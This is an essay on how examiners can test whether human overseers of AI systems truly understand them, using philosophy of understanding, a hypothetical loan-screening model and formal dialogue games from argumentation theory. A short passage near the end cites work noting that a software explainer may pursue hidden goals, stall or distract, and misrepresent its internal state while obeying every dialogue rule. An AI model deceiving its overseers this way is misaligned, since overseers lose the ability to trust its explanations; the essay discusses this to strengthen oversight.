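# Testing Whether Human Overseers Understand an AI System: Questioning Dialogues from Argumentation Theory

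## What does it mean for an overseer to understand an AI system, and not only recall its explanation?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person keeps the authority to judge, approve or stop what the system does. This only makes sense if the person understands the system to some degree, and often they understand little. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so nobody wrote down its rules, and most of what the overseer knows about them comes from an explanation supplied by the system itself or another AI. That explanation may have helped the overseer understand the system, or they may only remember a few sentences of it. Researchers in argumentation theory, the study of how people argue, question and explain in dialogue, have worked for decades on the kind of questioning that might reveal which has happened.

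*Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) points out that a diagnostic program can be right about a patient while doctors and software engineers struggle to work out the grounds for its diagnosis. One difficulty is that an advanced model may take hundreds or thousands of input variables and combine them so irregularly that no simple rule links a rise in one input to a rise or fall in the output. Another is that the program may combine features with no obvious connection, such as dark urine, abnormally large red blood cells and the fact that the patient has two children, into a single unit. A doctor can observe how such a unit changes the diagnosis without having any idea what it means. If she approves the diagnosis anyway, she is approving reasoning she did not understand.

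To judge how reliable the doctor's approval is, we need to distinguish three roles. The overseer, here the doctor, is the person responsible for judging, approving or stopping what the AI system does. The explainer, usually the system itself or another AI, explains the system's behaviour to the overseer. The examiner questions the overseer to find out what the overseer understands, and could be a hospital's safety officer, a colleague or a second AI.

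The three roles allow two conversations, one in which the doctor questions the program to get an explanation, and one in which an examiner questions the doctor to find out what she understood from the explanation. Bodlović and colleagues follow the first, using the case of a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, fever and a dry cough. The doctor asks the program why the patient has these symptoms, and the program answers that she has an anaemia in which the immune system destroys red blood cells. The doctor asks why it chose this anaemia and not acute leukaemia, and it answers that the anaemia is the better explanation. When the doctor asks why it is better, the program answers that leukaemia would not account for two of the laboratory findings. After these six moves the doctor has three answers, but nobody has asked her anything. An examiner would now ask her which laboratory finding would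 have to change before the program switched to leukaemia, and whether the diagnosis would be the same if the patient had never had a fever.

### The loan-screening model

An invented case illustrates what the examiner is looking for. A bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model approves 80% of them. According to the explanation the overseer received, the model weighs the applicant's income against their debt. This is true for almost every application. But the model also rejects about 1 application in 500 even though the applicant's income and debt would have earned approval. It does so for a reason the explanation leaves out, perhaps something about the postcode or a gap in the form. The overseer does not know that this reason exists.

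Out of 10,000 applications, the model approves 8,000 and rejects 2,000. Income and debt account for 1,980 of the rejections, and the unmentioned reason accounts for the other 20. Someone who knew nothing about the model and always guessed "approved" would be right 80% of the time, compared with 99.8% for someone who applied the explanation perfectly.

The bank's overseer might be able to repeat the explanation that the model "weighs income and debt" without knowing what this implies for any particular applicant. In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, Walton (2004) treats an explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. He borrows the historian R. G. Collingwood's warning that copying someone else's thoughts is not the same as understanding them.

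She might also understand the explanation well enough to reason with it. If an applicant has a middling salary and heavy debts, she can work out that the model will probably reject the application. She can also tell you that paying off a car loan would help and that changing the applicant's first name should make no difference.

Or she might understand the system, which means that she can do the same for what the model really does, including the 20 odd rejections. In this case she cannot. She fully understands the explanation, and studying it more would not help, because it does not contain what she is missing. If she were given the file of one of those 20 applicants, she would wrongly predict approval, though with good reasons.

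The fault lies in the explanation. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour, while a merely plausible one only sounds as if it does. The loan explanation is an awkward case because nothing in it is false as a general description, but it leaves something out. That omission makes it false when someone applies it to one of the 20, since "rejected because her debt was too high for her income" is untrue of that woman. The overseer can judge whether an explanation is plausible from what she already believes about lending, but to judge whether it is faithful she needs evidence about the model that did not come from the explainer.

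An examiner can use either the explanation or the model's observed decisions as the answer key for marking the overseer's answers. She gets everything right when marked against the explanation, but should get a few things wrong when marked against the decisions. A short test is unlikely to reveal those errors. If the examiner draws 20 applications at random, there is about a 96% chance that none of them is an odd rejection, in which case she gets full marks with either key.

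### Why recall is no test

Testing whether an overseer understands an explanation, and can do more than repeat it, takes some care. In *The Concept of Comprehension* (1972), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that we find out whether someone comprehends a theory by asking new questions about it, so that the person has to work out the answers instead of recalling them. If the questions ask only for information the person has already been given, a correct answer shows only that they have that information, in the way one can know the time of day.

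A person who understands the explanation and a person who has only memorised it will both say "income and debt", so that answer doesn't help the examiner tell which of them understands. They may answer differently when asked a question that is new to both. Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, finds that the principle of testing understanding with new questions is accepted almost everywhere in education and psychology. It is why teachers, employers and experimenters all ask people questions ranging from the familiar to the completely novel.

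A question with new numbers may not test understanding, because a person can answer it by following a procedure they have already learned. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Assessment of "Understanding"* recounts that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found first-year physics students who could solve fairly sophisticated problems about moving bodies without error. Many of them could not draw the path of an object cut loose from a swinging pendulum, although their own equations implied it. The pendulum question revealed this gap because no practised routine led to the answer. The same essay mentions students who were all adept at division, though few knew why the procedure worked. Similarly, if an overseer has seen the model's verdict on an income of 40,000, asking her about 41,000 does not show whether she understands the model.

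Scriven's test does not by itself show that an overseer understands the AI system. Scriven was writing about understanding a theory, but an overseer has to understand both the explanation, which is a theory, and the machine it describes. She can pass his test by correctly answering new questions about the income-and-debt account and still wrongly predict approval for the 20.

### Abilities, or knowledge of explanations?

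The new questions are supposed to detect understanding, and the idea that understanding requires more than true beliefs is ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites scholars who think Plato's and Aristotle's word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because a person who has it sees a subject systematically and grasps the causes of things. Philosophers returned to the topic in earnest only around the turn of this century, and two of the accounts of understanding they have given since matter for anyone designing a test.

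Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), ties understanding to a set of abilities. Let *p* be some fact, say that the model rejected a certain applicant, and let *q* be the reason for it, that his debts were too large for his income. Someone who understands why *p* believes that *p*, believes that *q* is why, and in suitable circumstances can do the following:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
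2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or probably *p*;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, from a slightly different reason to a slightly different result;
5. given *p*, supply *q* as the explanation;
6. given the similar result, supply the explanation that fits it.

The fourth and sixth items matter most, since someone with a good memory could do much of the rest without understanding. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, quotes Hills's own summary that someone who understands can explain why *p* and "can do the same in similar circumstances". Bodlović and colleagues borrow one of Hills's examples from ethics. Someone who argues against eating meat because animals suffer under modern farming understands that argument only if they can also reason correctly about animals that do not suffer, or that never lived on a farm.

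Kareem Khalifa thinks that philosophers have overstated the role of abilities in understanding. In *EMU Defended*, a reply to the philosopher Mark Newman, he argues that a person understands why *p* when there is some *q* that the person knows explains *p*. He breaks this knowledge into three parts: knowing that *q* is true, that *p* is true, and what the correct explanatory link between them is. Understanding improves as this knowledge becomes broader and more detailed.

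Newman argued against the view that understanding is only knowing an explanation. Suppose somebody learns by rote that an aeroplane flies because of the difference in air pressure above and below the wing, but can't say how a hang-glider stays up. Newman concluded that she knows the explanation without understanding it, so understanding must involve knowing how to do something. Khalifa has two replies. First, a person who can explain the hang-glider knows an explanation for gliders as well as one for planes, and probably also knows more about which properties of a wing produce lift. Second, even if understanding requires abilities, knowledge already requires them too, because to know that an explanation is correct, a person needs a reliable way to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones.

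Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, also places understanding within knowledge, against what he calls the prevailing tide. Rancourt argues the opposite. He holds that a person understands a subject when they can pick out the relevant information and use it to answer questions in that subject, and that no set of beliefs guarantees this ability. He also points out that accounts of understanding *why* a fact holds, such as Khalifa's, do not obviously extend to understanding a whole subject matter. This objection matters here because a loan model is more like a subject matter than a single fact.

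This dispute matters less to an examiner than its intensity suggests, because Hills and Khalifa both expect the rote learner to fail on the hang-glider and disagree only about what to call the thing she lacks. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, an earlier paper by Newman, places two accounts at opposite ends of a spectrum, yet both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. Hills and Khalifa also both require that *q* really be the reason, so they agree that an overseer who attributes one of the 20 odd rejections to the applicant's debts does not understand it, however fluently she talks.

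The bank's overseer needs these abilities because she approves the model for applications that nobody has filed yet, so she has to understand how it treats similar but different cases. Bodlović and colleagues argue, roughly, that a doctor has little use for them. A doctor wants to know whether *this* woman has *this* anaemia. If the patient was never a drug addict, it is useless to know whether the program would have answered differently had she been one. They do concede that some changed-case questions matter, because a doctor who cannot say how the diagnosis would change for a man, or for a woman of 62, may well be misjudging the evidence about her own patient. Their argument is fairly persuasive for decisions about single cases, but the overseer's approval covers many cases at once.

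### Three awkward overseers

The accounts look tidy until one tries them on people who have part of what is wanted.

An overseer who knows the likely questions in advance can memorise the answers without understanding the system. If the explanation sorts a bank's applicants into 30 bands of income and 30 of debt, there are only 900 combinations, and a determined person could memorise the result for each. She could then answer any question of the form "what happens to an applicant like this?" without reasoning at all. Rancourt argues that memorising a list can be an effective way to answer questions but is not understanding, because the answers have to come from reasoning about the subject. An examiner who sees only the answers can't directly tell how she produced them, but can ask questions the list doesn't cover, such as who would gain if the bank began to count a spouse's salary, or why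 two applicants with the same debt get different results. Adding a third variable with 30 bands would also increase the list to 27,000 entries. Memorising works only while someone other than the examiner fixes the form of the questions, which is a good reason for the examiner to choose it.

The experienced overseer is a harder case. He has watched the model make 20,000 decisions, about 40 of them odd rejections. He predicts the next result correctly almost every time, sometimes even an odd one, but can't say why. Rancourt handles such cases by specifying exactly what is being understood. He imagines that utilitarianism is true but that Kantian ethics is a better guide to which actions are right. The Kantian then has a better understanding of which actions are right than the utilitarian, but a worse understanding of why they are right. In the same way, the experienced overseer has a better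 understanding of which applications fail than the overseer who has mastered the explanation, but she better understands why they fail, at least for the 1,980 ordinary ones.

His ability to predict the model's decisions is valuable for oversight, since he may notice a problem that she would miss. But he cannot say whether the bank should stop the model. His predictions would be the same whether the unmentioned reason is a sign of fraud, which the bank may want to keep, or a stand-in for ethnicity, which the bank has to remove. Similarly, an overseer with a copy of the model could predict every decision by running it, and would know no more about it than before. Rancourt describes recent accounts on which an oracle's correct answers give no understanding, because one has to see how to derive them. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks add that one should be able to see roughly what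 follows from a theory without doing the full calculation.

An overseer may also have a simplified model that is false but works. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be true to the facts. Hannon lists Linda Zagzebski, Catherine Elgin and Wayne Riggs as saying that it does not, and Duncan Pritchard, Michael Strevens, John Greco and Hills as holding that at least some kinds do, including understanding why. Rancourt also says that it does not. In his main example, two students have equal mathematical skill. One learns general relativity, and the other learns Newton's mechanics, which she believes to be exactly true. If we assume that relativity is true, the first student has the truer beliefs. But when both are asked about the motions of the planets, the first spends hours failing to solve the field equations, while the second derives orbits that are very nearly right. The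 second student answers more new questions and reasons better about the subject, so on either measure her false theory gives her a better understanding of planetary motion.

A natural objection is that her ability depends on an unstated true belief, that Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for practical purposes. Rancourt replies that she does not reason from that belief. Her derivations start from Newton's laws, which she treats as true, and she has the ability before she has ever thought about margins of error.

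The bank case is similar. A colleague who has the model's complete table of numerical weights but can do nothing with it has the truth, yet the overseer who believes the model decides by income and debt has most or all of the understanding. But Newton's errors are tiny wherever his laws are in ordinary use, and physicists know where they grow, whereas the income-and-debt account is exactly right for 9,980 applications and completely wrong for 20. Nobody has told the overseer which 20, or that they exist. I think Rancourt's own advice to be strict about the topic settles the matter once we ask what the overseer is there to do. The simplification gives her understanding if the topic is how many loans the bank will make next month. But it gives her next to nothing on whether the model turns anybody away for a bad reason, which an overseer is there to judge.

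Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can gain understanding from an explanation that is correct only by luck. Pritchard imagines a man who finds his house on fire and asks a woman dressed as a firefighter what happened. She is on her way to a costume party and makes up an answer, a short circuit in the kitchen, which happens to be correct. Pritchard denies that the man understands why his house is burning. Jonathan Kvanvig considers someone who reads a history book whose author guessed everything correctly, and he thinks the reader does understand the history. Rancourt agrees with Kvanvig, because people can gain abilities through luck. An examiner cannot settle this by questioning the overseer about the model, since an overseer whose explainer guessed correctly would give the same answers as one whose explainer knew. Whether the explainer knew or guessed may not matter much for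 judging the present model, but it matters a great deal for whether the overseer should believe the same explainer next time.

### Why not just ask?

Testing would be unnecessary if people could tell whether they understood something, but philosophers disagree about whether they can. Zagzebski holds that there is no gap between seeming to understand and understanding. Hills, Grimm and J. D. Trout disagree, and Trout attributes the feeling of understanding largely to hindsight bias and overconfidence. Khalifa is less critical of the feeling, arguing that the "aha" moment comes when a person believes that they know an explanation and misleads when that belief is false. Peter Lipton defended the feeling more strongly, calling it a reliable though fallible guide.

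The best-known evidence comes from psychology. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) describes twelve studies. In the first, graduate students learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow and deep understanding of a device, and then rated how well they understood a long list of things. The researchers asked them for a full, step-by-step causal account of how a few of these work, such as a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter, after which the students rated themselves again. They gave another rating after a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and a final one after reading an expert's description.

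They rated their understanding lower after writing the account and facing the diagnostic question than they had at the start. They had believed they understood the lock until they had to say what happens inside it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it again with undergraduates and with other devices.

In later studies, Rozenblit and Keil ran similar procedures on other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, the plots of films and how to carry out a familiar task. The overconfidence was much weaker or absent, which counts against the idea that writing a long answer simply makes people modest. It returned for natural phenomena such as tides, so it seems to be specific to explanations of how things work, which is the kind of knowledge an overseer needs. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion strongest where the parts of a mechanism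 are visible, and they suggested that people mistake what they could work out while looking at the device for what they already know. A screen that shows an applicant's income and debt beside the verdict might well have the same effect, though their studies used no such screens.

This problem also arises in formal models of dialogue. In *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, Arioua and Croitoru (2015) count an explanation as successful once the listener declares that nothing remains unclear, though they admit that nobody can be certain the listener has understood. They mention an alternative, the examination stage that Walton added to his own model. Walton warns that being confident of having understood can be highly misleading.

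Overseers who can only repeat the explanation can test themselves by writing out how the system works and seeing whether they get stuck. The bank's overseer would not get stuck, though. She would write a clear page on income and debt, answer a diagnostic question or two, and finish more confident than she began, and her confidence in the explanation would be justified. Rozenblit and Keil's students found a gap in their own account, but she could not find one by inspecting hers, because what is missing is a fact about the model.

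### A working definition

For the purpose of testing, an overseer understands an AI system to the degree that she can do three things in cases that are new to her but within her responsibility: predict what the system will do, give the reason that actually produces the result, and say how the result would change if the facts of the case changed. She must reach her answers through her own reasoning, and they are correct if they match the system's behaviour, whether or not they match its explanation.

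The abilities in the definition come from Hills, and the degrees come from Rancourt. For Rancourt, understanding varies with how reliably a person answers questions, how wide a range of questions they can handle and how central those questions are. The definition also requires real reasons, as Hills and Khalifa both do. An overseer may rely on a simplified explanation if they know roughly where it stops working, but a feeling of having understood does not count. An organisation has to decide separately how much understanding is enough for a given post.

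By this standard, the bank's overseer partly understands the system. She would understand it much better if she knew that about one rejection in a hundred has nothing to do with income or debt, even if she didn't know the unmentioned reason for it. She could then pull the rejected files in which income and debt both look fine and ask somebody why those applications were rejected.

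## How does a dialogue game work?

An examiner has to question an overseer to find out whether she can predict a system's decisions and give the real reasons for them. In ordinary conversation, she might answer a slightly different question from the one she was asked, or contradict something she said half an hour earlier without either of them noticing. Argumentation theorists add structure with a dialogue game, a formal model in which participants make moves under fixed rules, each move has a defined effect, and the exchange has a defined end. A bank that wrote such a game to examine its overseers would have an interrogation protocol, a set of rules for who may ask what, which answers count, and how to judge the result.

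Medieval scholars studied games of disputation, but modern research on them begins with Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970). Charles Hamblin, who taught philosophy at the University of New South Wales, started from a problem in logic textbooks, which covered fallacies that their theory of valid inference did not explain. For example, "The model is fair, therefore the model is fair" is a valid deduction. It only goes wrong when someone offers it to a person who doubts that the model is fair, and a theory of premises and conclusions doesn't include that person. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, recalls that in Hamblin's seminar every question about logic became a question about an exchange between at least two people.

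Whether a question is fair can also depend on what came before it. "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" is a textbook fallacy, but Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, points out that it is reasonable to ask someone who admitted the cheating earlier in the same cross-examination. To judge the question, we need to know what the respondent has already granted. Hamblin's commitment store is a public record of the statements a participant has asserted or conceded and must defend or retract.

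Hamblin's other idea was to take all possible sequences of utterances and write rules that pick out the legal ones. A referee can then check a rule such as "Questions must be answered". If one participant has just asked "Is it the case that *p*?", the dialogue stays legal only if the other says "*p*", "it is not the case that *p*" or "I'm not sure that *p*". The third answer turned out to be a problem because Hamblin's game had no rules for winning or losing, so, as Walton notes, a player could reply "no commitment" to every question. An overseer could do the same throughout an examination.

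### What Hamblin's successors added

Jim Mackenzie introduced the best-known successor, DC, in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979). A player can state something, withdraw it, ask whether it is true, challenge it ("why *p*?") or demand that the other player resolve an inconsistency. *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories* (Moore and Hobbes, 1996) sets out the rules of DC and adapts it for a computer that would debate with students. Both players' stores start empty. A statement goes into the hearer's store as well as the speaker's, because silence counts as consent, and it stays in the hearer's store unless the hearer challenges or withdraws it. A challenge to *p* removes *p* from the challenger's store and puts "why *p*" in its place.

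DC uses that last entry to stop people arguing in circles. Suppose one player states *p*, the other asks why, the first offers *q* as the reason, and the other asks why *q*. The first player cannot answer with *p*, because the challenger's store still contains "why *p*". The rule about silence would work poorly for examining an overseer, though, because whatever the examiner said would enter her store even if she said nothing.

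DC has no winner and no defined end. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which sorted dialogues by their goals, included a game that has both. The game is for persuasion dialogue, in which the players start out disagreeing and each tries to persuade the other. According to Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006), it stops after a fixed number of turns. The player defending a claim wins if her opponent has conceded it by then, and loses if she has retracted it.

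Walton and Krabbe also divided the commitment store into assertions, which a player must defend when challenged, and concessions, which she has merely granted and need not defend. If an examiner suggests that the model ignores postcodes and the overseer agrees, she has only made a concession, so he cannot require her to give a reason. He can require one if she makes the claim herself.

Another part of the store, the "dark side", holds commitments that a player has never stated and may not be aware of. In one of Walton's games, if a player says "no commitment" to a statement on her dark side, the statement moves into the open, where her opponent can use it against her. This stops players from answering "no commitment" endlessly, but only because the game treats the dark side as a definite set of statements, and nobody has such a list for a real overseer.

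Henry Prakken developed a framework for a kind of argument that Walton and Krabbe's game could not handle. In his example, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but replies that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, she has to accept or challenge Paul's unstated premise that a car with an airbag is safe. If she accepts it, both premises are in her store, so she also has to accept that the car is safe. She cannot grant that the airbag is a good reason and argue that something else outweighs it, because the rules do not allow counterarguments. Prakken's framework, presented in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005), allows arguments that new information can defeat. Players can return to an earlier point and try a different reply, and the rules determine who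 is currently winning at every stage.

### The parts of a dialogue system

Prakken describes the earlier games in a common format, which also serves as a list of what anyone designing a new one has to decide. The designer needs a purpose, in this case settling a difference of opinion, and a logic that determines what counts as an argument. The other parts are:

- The *topic language* contains the statements that the players argue about, such as "the model rejected this application", together with their denials.
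- The *communication language* contains the moves that players can make with those statements, such as claiming one or challenging it.
- The *participants* are the players, of whom there are at least two. The proponent defends the statement at issue, the opponent doubts it, and there may be neutral third parties.
- The *protocol* gives the legal moves at each point. Mathematically it is a function *P* that takes the dialogue so far, *d*, and returns the set of moves *P(d)* allowed next.
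- The *turn-taking rule* determines who may move next, and whether the turn passes after each move or only after several.
- The *effect rules* determine how each move changes the commitment stores. A store after a move depends only on the move and on what the store held just before it.
- The *termination rule* determines when the dialogue is over, which is when no legal move remains and *P(d)* is the empty set.
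- The *outcome rules* determine the result. A negotiation ends in a division of goods, for example, and a persuasion dialogue in a winner and a loser.

A designer can also add a context, a fixed body of knowledge that no player may dispute. In a legal game, this could be the relevant statutes. A bank could use its lending policy or its record of the model's past decisions.

The basic game in Prakken's 2005 framework has five moves, and every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it.

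| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | why *p* | concede *p* | adds *p* |
| why *p* | argue *p* since *q* | retract *p* | none |
| argue *p* since *q* | why *q*; a counterargument that defeats the argument | concede *q*; concede *p* | adds *p* and *q* |
| concede *p* | none | none | adds *p* |
| retract *p* | none | none | removes *p* |

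Players may not reply to their own moves, give the same reply to the same move twice, or attack a point they have already conceded. They must also direct a concession to the move where the statement first appeared, so a player persuaded by an argument for a claim concedes the claim itself.

To find the current winner, we label each claim, challenge and argument "in" or "out". A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it (conceding one premise of an argument does not count) or if every attack on it is out, so an unanswered move is in. All other moves are out. The proponent is winning whenever her opening claim is in. For example, she is winning when she first makes the claim. When the opponent asks why, the unanswered challenge is in, so her claim is out and she is losing. Once she gives a reason, the challenge is out and she is winning again.

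### A short game about the loan model

Suppose the bank's overseer is the proponent and an examiner, who has been through some old files, is the opponent. They need four statements:

- ONLY: the model rejects applications only because of income and debt.
- EXPLAINED: the explanation gives income and debt as the model's reasons, and no others.
- FILE: the model rejected application 4127, although its income and debt would have earned approval.
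- LOG: the bank's decision log records that rejection and the applicant's figures.

Suppose also that the game's logic ranks a recorded decision above a general description, so an argument from FILE defeats an argument from EXPLAINED.

| | Player | Move | Overseer's store | Examiner's store | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseer | claim ONLY | ONLY | empty | Overseer |
| 2 | Examiner | why ONLY | ONLY | empty | Examiner |
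| 3 | Overseer | argue ONLY since EXPLAINED | ONLY, EXPLAINED | empty | Overseer |
| 4 | Examiner | concede EXPLAINED | ONLY, EXPLAINED | EXPLAINED | Overseer |
| 5 | Examiner | argue not-ONLY since FILE | ONLY, EXPLAINED | EXPLAINED, FILE, not-ONLY | Examiner |
| 6 | Overseer | why FILE | ONLY, EXPLAINED | EXPLAINED, FILE, not-ONLY | Overseer |
| 7 | Examiner | argue FILE since LOG | ONLY, EXPLAINED | EXPLAINED, FILE, not-ONLY, LOG | Examiner |
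| 8 | Overseer | concede FILE | ONLY, EXPLAINED, FILE | EXPLAINED, FILE, not-ONLY, LOG | Examiner |
| 9 | Overseer | retract ONLY | EXPLAINED, FILE | EXPLAINED, FILE, not-ONLY, LOG | Examiner |

At move 4 the examiner grants that the explanation names only income and debt. This doesn't weaken his case, because he disputes what the overseer infers from it. Move 5 attacks her argument at move 3. Nobody has answered move 5, so it is in. That puts move 3 out, which leaves the challenge at move 2 in and her opening claim out. She reverses all of this at move 6 just by asking for evidence, and the examiner reverses it again by producing the log. After move 8 she is committed to both ONLY and FILE, which cannot both be true. At move 9 she returns to the challenge at move 2 and gives up ONLY, so the examiner wins.

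If the examiner had instead drawn a few applications at random, he would probably have found no odd rejection among them. Without one, he could only have made further challenges at move 4, and she could have answered those by showing him the explanation. If he had then conceded ONLY, she would have won outright with a false claim.

The game would still have worked as designed. Prakken sets out to prove that the opening claim is "in" exactly when the arguments that the players have successfully defended support it, provided the players have made every argument that their statements allow. So a fact that neither player mentions has no effect on the result.

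### Why a commitment is not a belief

When the overseer retracts ONLY, she may still believe it. Or she may have stopped believing it as soon as she heard about the file, and asked for evidence just to save face. The stores would be the same in both cases. A commitment is a public position that the other players can expect her to defend, whether or not she believes it. Prakken gives the example of a suspect who knows he is guilty but pleads innocent, which commits him to his innocence even though he doesn't believe in it.

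Hamblin deliberately spoke of what people accept rather than what they believe. Mackenzie connects this choice with Karl Popper, who had taught Hamblin, and Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose follower Hamblin considered himself. Popper and Wittgenstein disagreed about a great deal, but neither wanted to base an account of language or knowledge on belief. Rules about what players have said are also more practical, because anyone with a transcript can check them, which is impossible for rules about belief. Moore and Hobbes compare the store to a slate that everyone can inspect. They add that the store lets a machine take part in an argument without anyone having to concede that the machine has beliefs.

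Some theorists have put beliefs into the rules anyway. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken examines a game by Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud in which players must accept a claim if their own beliefs, together with the other player's commitments, support it well enough. This rule can make players accept claims too easily. Suppose an explainer claims that the loan model is fair, and its only reason is that the model passed an audit. The overseer knows that the model failed the audit, but she has no argument that the model is *unfair*. The explainer's claim already counts as an argument for fairness because it is one of the explainer's commitments. She therefore has to concede the claim before she hears the one reason for it, which she could have refuted. Prakken suggests letting players reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, which would remove the problem.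 However, a human examiner would still be unable to tell whether a human overseer was following the rule.

A commitment store therefore records what the overseer will defend, and the examiner has to infer from this whether she understands. After move 3, an overseer who has memorised the explanation would have the same store as one who can reason with it. The examiner can begin to tell them apart by challenging a claim that the explanation does not explicitly settle. Even then, the rules only require the overseer's argument to have the right conclusion and to be valid in the game's logic. The examiner has to check against an answer key whether its premises are true of the model.

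Losing doesn't prove that she fails to understand, either. The experienced overseer who can predict the model's decisions but not explain them would have to retract at the first challenge. A nervous overseer who understood the system well but disliked confrontation might do the same.

### What the rules gain, and what they leave out

In free conversation, an overseer who dislikes a question can say that the matter is complicated and move on. In Prakken's game, an unanswered "why" leaves her claim "out", so she is losing until she gives a reason. Prakken cautions that, strictly, her only obligation is to make a legal move when it is her turn. Some protocols require an immediate answer to the previous move, while others let her postpone a reply that may become irrelevant. He thinks the choice should depend on the setting, with strict rules when time is short and looser ones when people have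 time to explore. In an examination, letting the overseer go back and try a second argument seems worth the extra time, since she may put her first answer badly.

The stores also make contradictions easy to find. When the overseer held both ONLY and FILE, the examiner could have pointed to the two entries, and in DC or in Walton and Krabbe's game he could have demanded that she give one up. Mackenzie limits such demands to inconsistencies that people recognise immediately. If a player accepts *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*", then *q* counts as an immediate consequence, but *r* does not. This seems fair to overseers, who should not fail because they overlooked something several steps away. But an examiner who sees a deeper conflict has to lead the overseer to it one question at a time.

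A fixed protocol also lets a bank compare sessions. If two overseers start from the same claim and the examiner produces the same file, the bank can see, for example, that one gave up ONLY at once while the other held on to it for six more moves. It can stop both sessions after half an hour and still have a result, because there is always a current winner. But the rules do not determine which questions are asked, and sessions with different questions would not be very comparable.

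That choice is a matter of strategy, which Prakken deliberately keeps outside the dialogue system. The rules determine which moves are legal, not which are good. A player who is short of arguments can "filibuster" by asking why *p*, then why *q* when *q* is the reason given, and so on until the other player gets tired. An overseer could have done this at move 8 by asking why she should trust the log. One remedy is to put the log into the context, where nobody may dispute it. Another is to appoint a referee who can reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever doubts the log has to give a reason.

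The formalism also leaves out most of what words mean. The logic treats ONLY and FILE as symbols, regardless of what they are about. If the overseer takes "debt" to mean everything an applicant owes and the examiner takes it to mean the monthly repayments, they can agree on every statement in their stores and still disagree about the model. Moore and Hobbes present this narrowness partly as an advantage, because a computer that tracks only explicit moves doesn't need to work out what the speaker intended. A human examiner does, and would have to ask the overseer what she means by "debt".

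Finally, the game does not ensure honesty, and Prakken acknowledges that its participants can lie. McBurney and Parsons, in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, consider using dialogue games to assess explanations of automated decisions, and they see no guarantee that a software participant's stated goals are its real ones. The program might join a dialogue only to delay or distract another participant, or faulty code might make it act against its stated goals without any insincerity. They also cite Wooldridge's result that a sufficiently clever program can always present a false picture of its internal state to an outside observer. Such a program could follow every rule in the move table while explaining the loan model to the overseer, and she could not tell from the commitment stores that it was lying.

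## Does persuasion or inquiry reveal more about what the overseer understands?

A commitment store records what an overseer will defend, but how much this tells an examiner depends on why she is talking. Someone who wants to win an argument may leave out facts that hurt her case, while someone solving a problem with a colleague has no reason to. Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* sorts dialogues by the situation they start from, the goal that the participants share and the aim that each of them pursues individually. Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, summarise the six types:

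| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Individual aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | conflicting points of view | resolve the conflict by talking | persuade the other |
| Inquiry | nobody knows the answer | more knowledge, and agreement on it | find a proof or destroy one |
| Negotiation | conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | make a deal | get the best of the deal |
| Information-seeking | one person lacks knowledge | spread the knowledge | gain, pass on, show or hide it |
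| Deliberation | a need to act | reach a decision | influence the decision |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | antagonism | reach an accommodation | hit out at the other and win over onlookers |

Persuasion and inquiry seem the most likely types of dialogue to show how well an overseer can reason about a model, because they are the two built around proving or refuting a statement. Other types have different purposes. A bank negotiates when it buys a loan model, its managers deliberate when they decide whether to keep it, and the overseer seeks information when she asks the model why it rejected someone.

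McBurney and Parsons criticize the typology, arguing that a dialogue is not an agent and so cannot have goals. At best, it has the goals its participants share, and they may share none.

Greenwood and colleagues define the types more precisely by what two people believe about a single statement. If one believes it and the other believes the opposite, either can try to persuade the other. If only one has an opinion, the other can seek information, and if neither has one, they can begin an inquiry. If both believe the statement, they have nothing to discuss. The bank's overseer and an explainer that believes its own explanation are in this position. Both think the model rejects applications only because of income and debt, so neither has a reason to start a dialogue that might correct them, and someone else has to raise the doubt.

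### What a concession proves

Suppose the explainer wants to persuade the overseer that the model is fair. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton defines rational persuasion by four conditions. The overseer must start out not accepting the claim, the explainer must present an argument for it, the overseer must accept all the argument's premises, and the argument must be valid by the standards both adopted at the opening of the dialogue.

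None of these conditions requires the premises to be true. If the overseer accepts that the model considers only income and debt, and that any model that considers only those is fair, the explainer can rationally persuade her that this model is fair. Her concession would show that she can follow a short argument, even though she has not noticed that one of its premises is false.

A concession can also come very early. In Krabbe (1999), *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Peter tells Olga that the fine skating weather is holding. She asks why, he cites the almanac, and she agrees that they can count on it. Krabbe considers this dialogue successful and within the rules. An overseer could likewise ask why the model is fair, hear that it passed an audit, and concede. Her concession alone wouldn't show whether she had weighed the audit carefully, deferred to the system because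 it sounded confident, or just wanted to finish.

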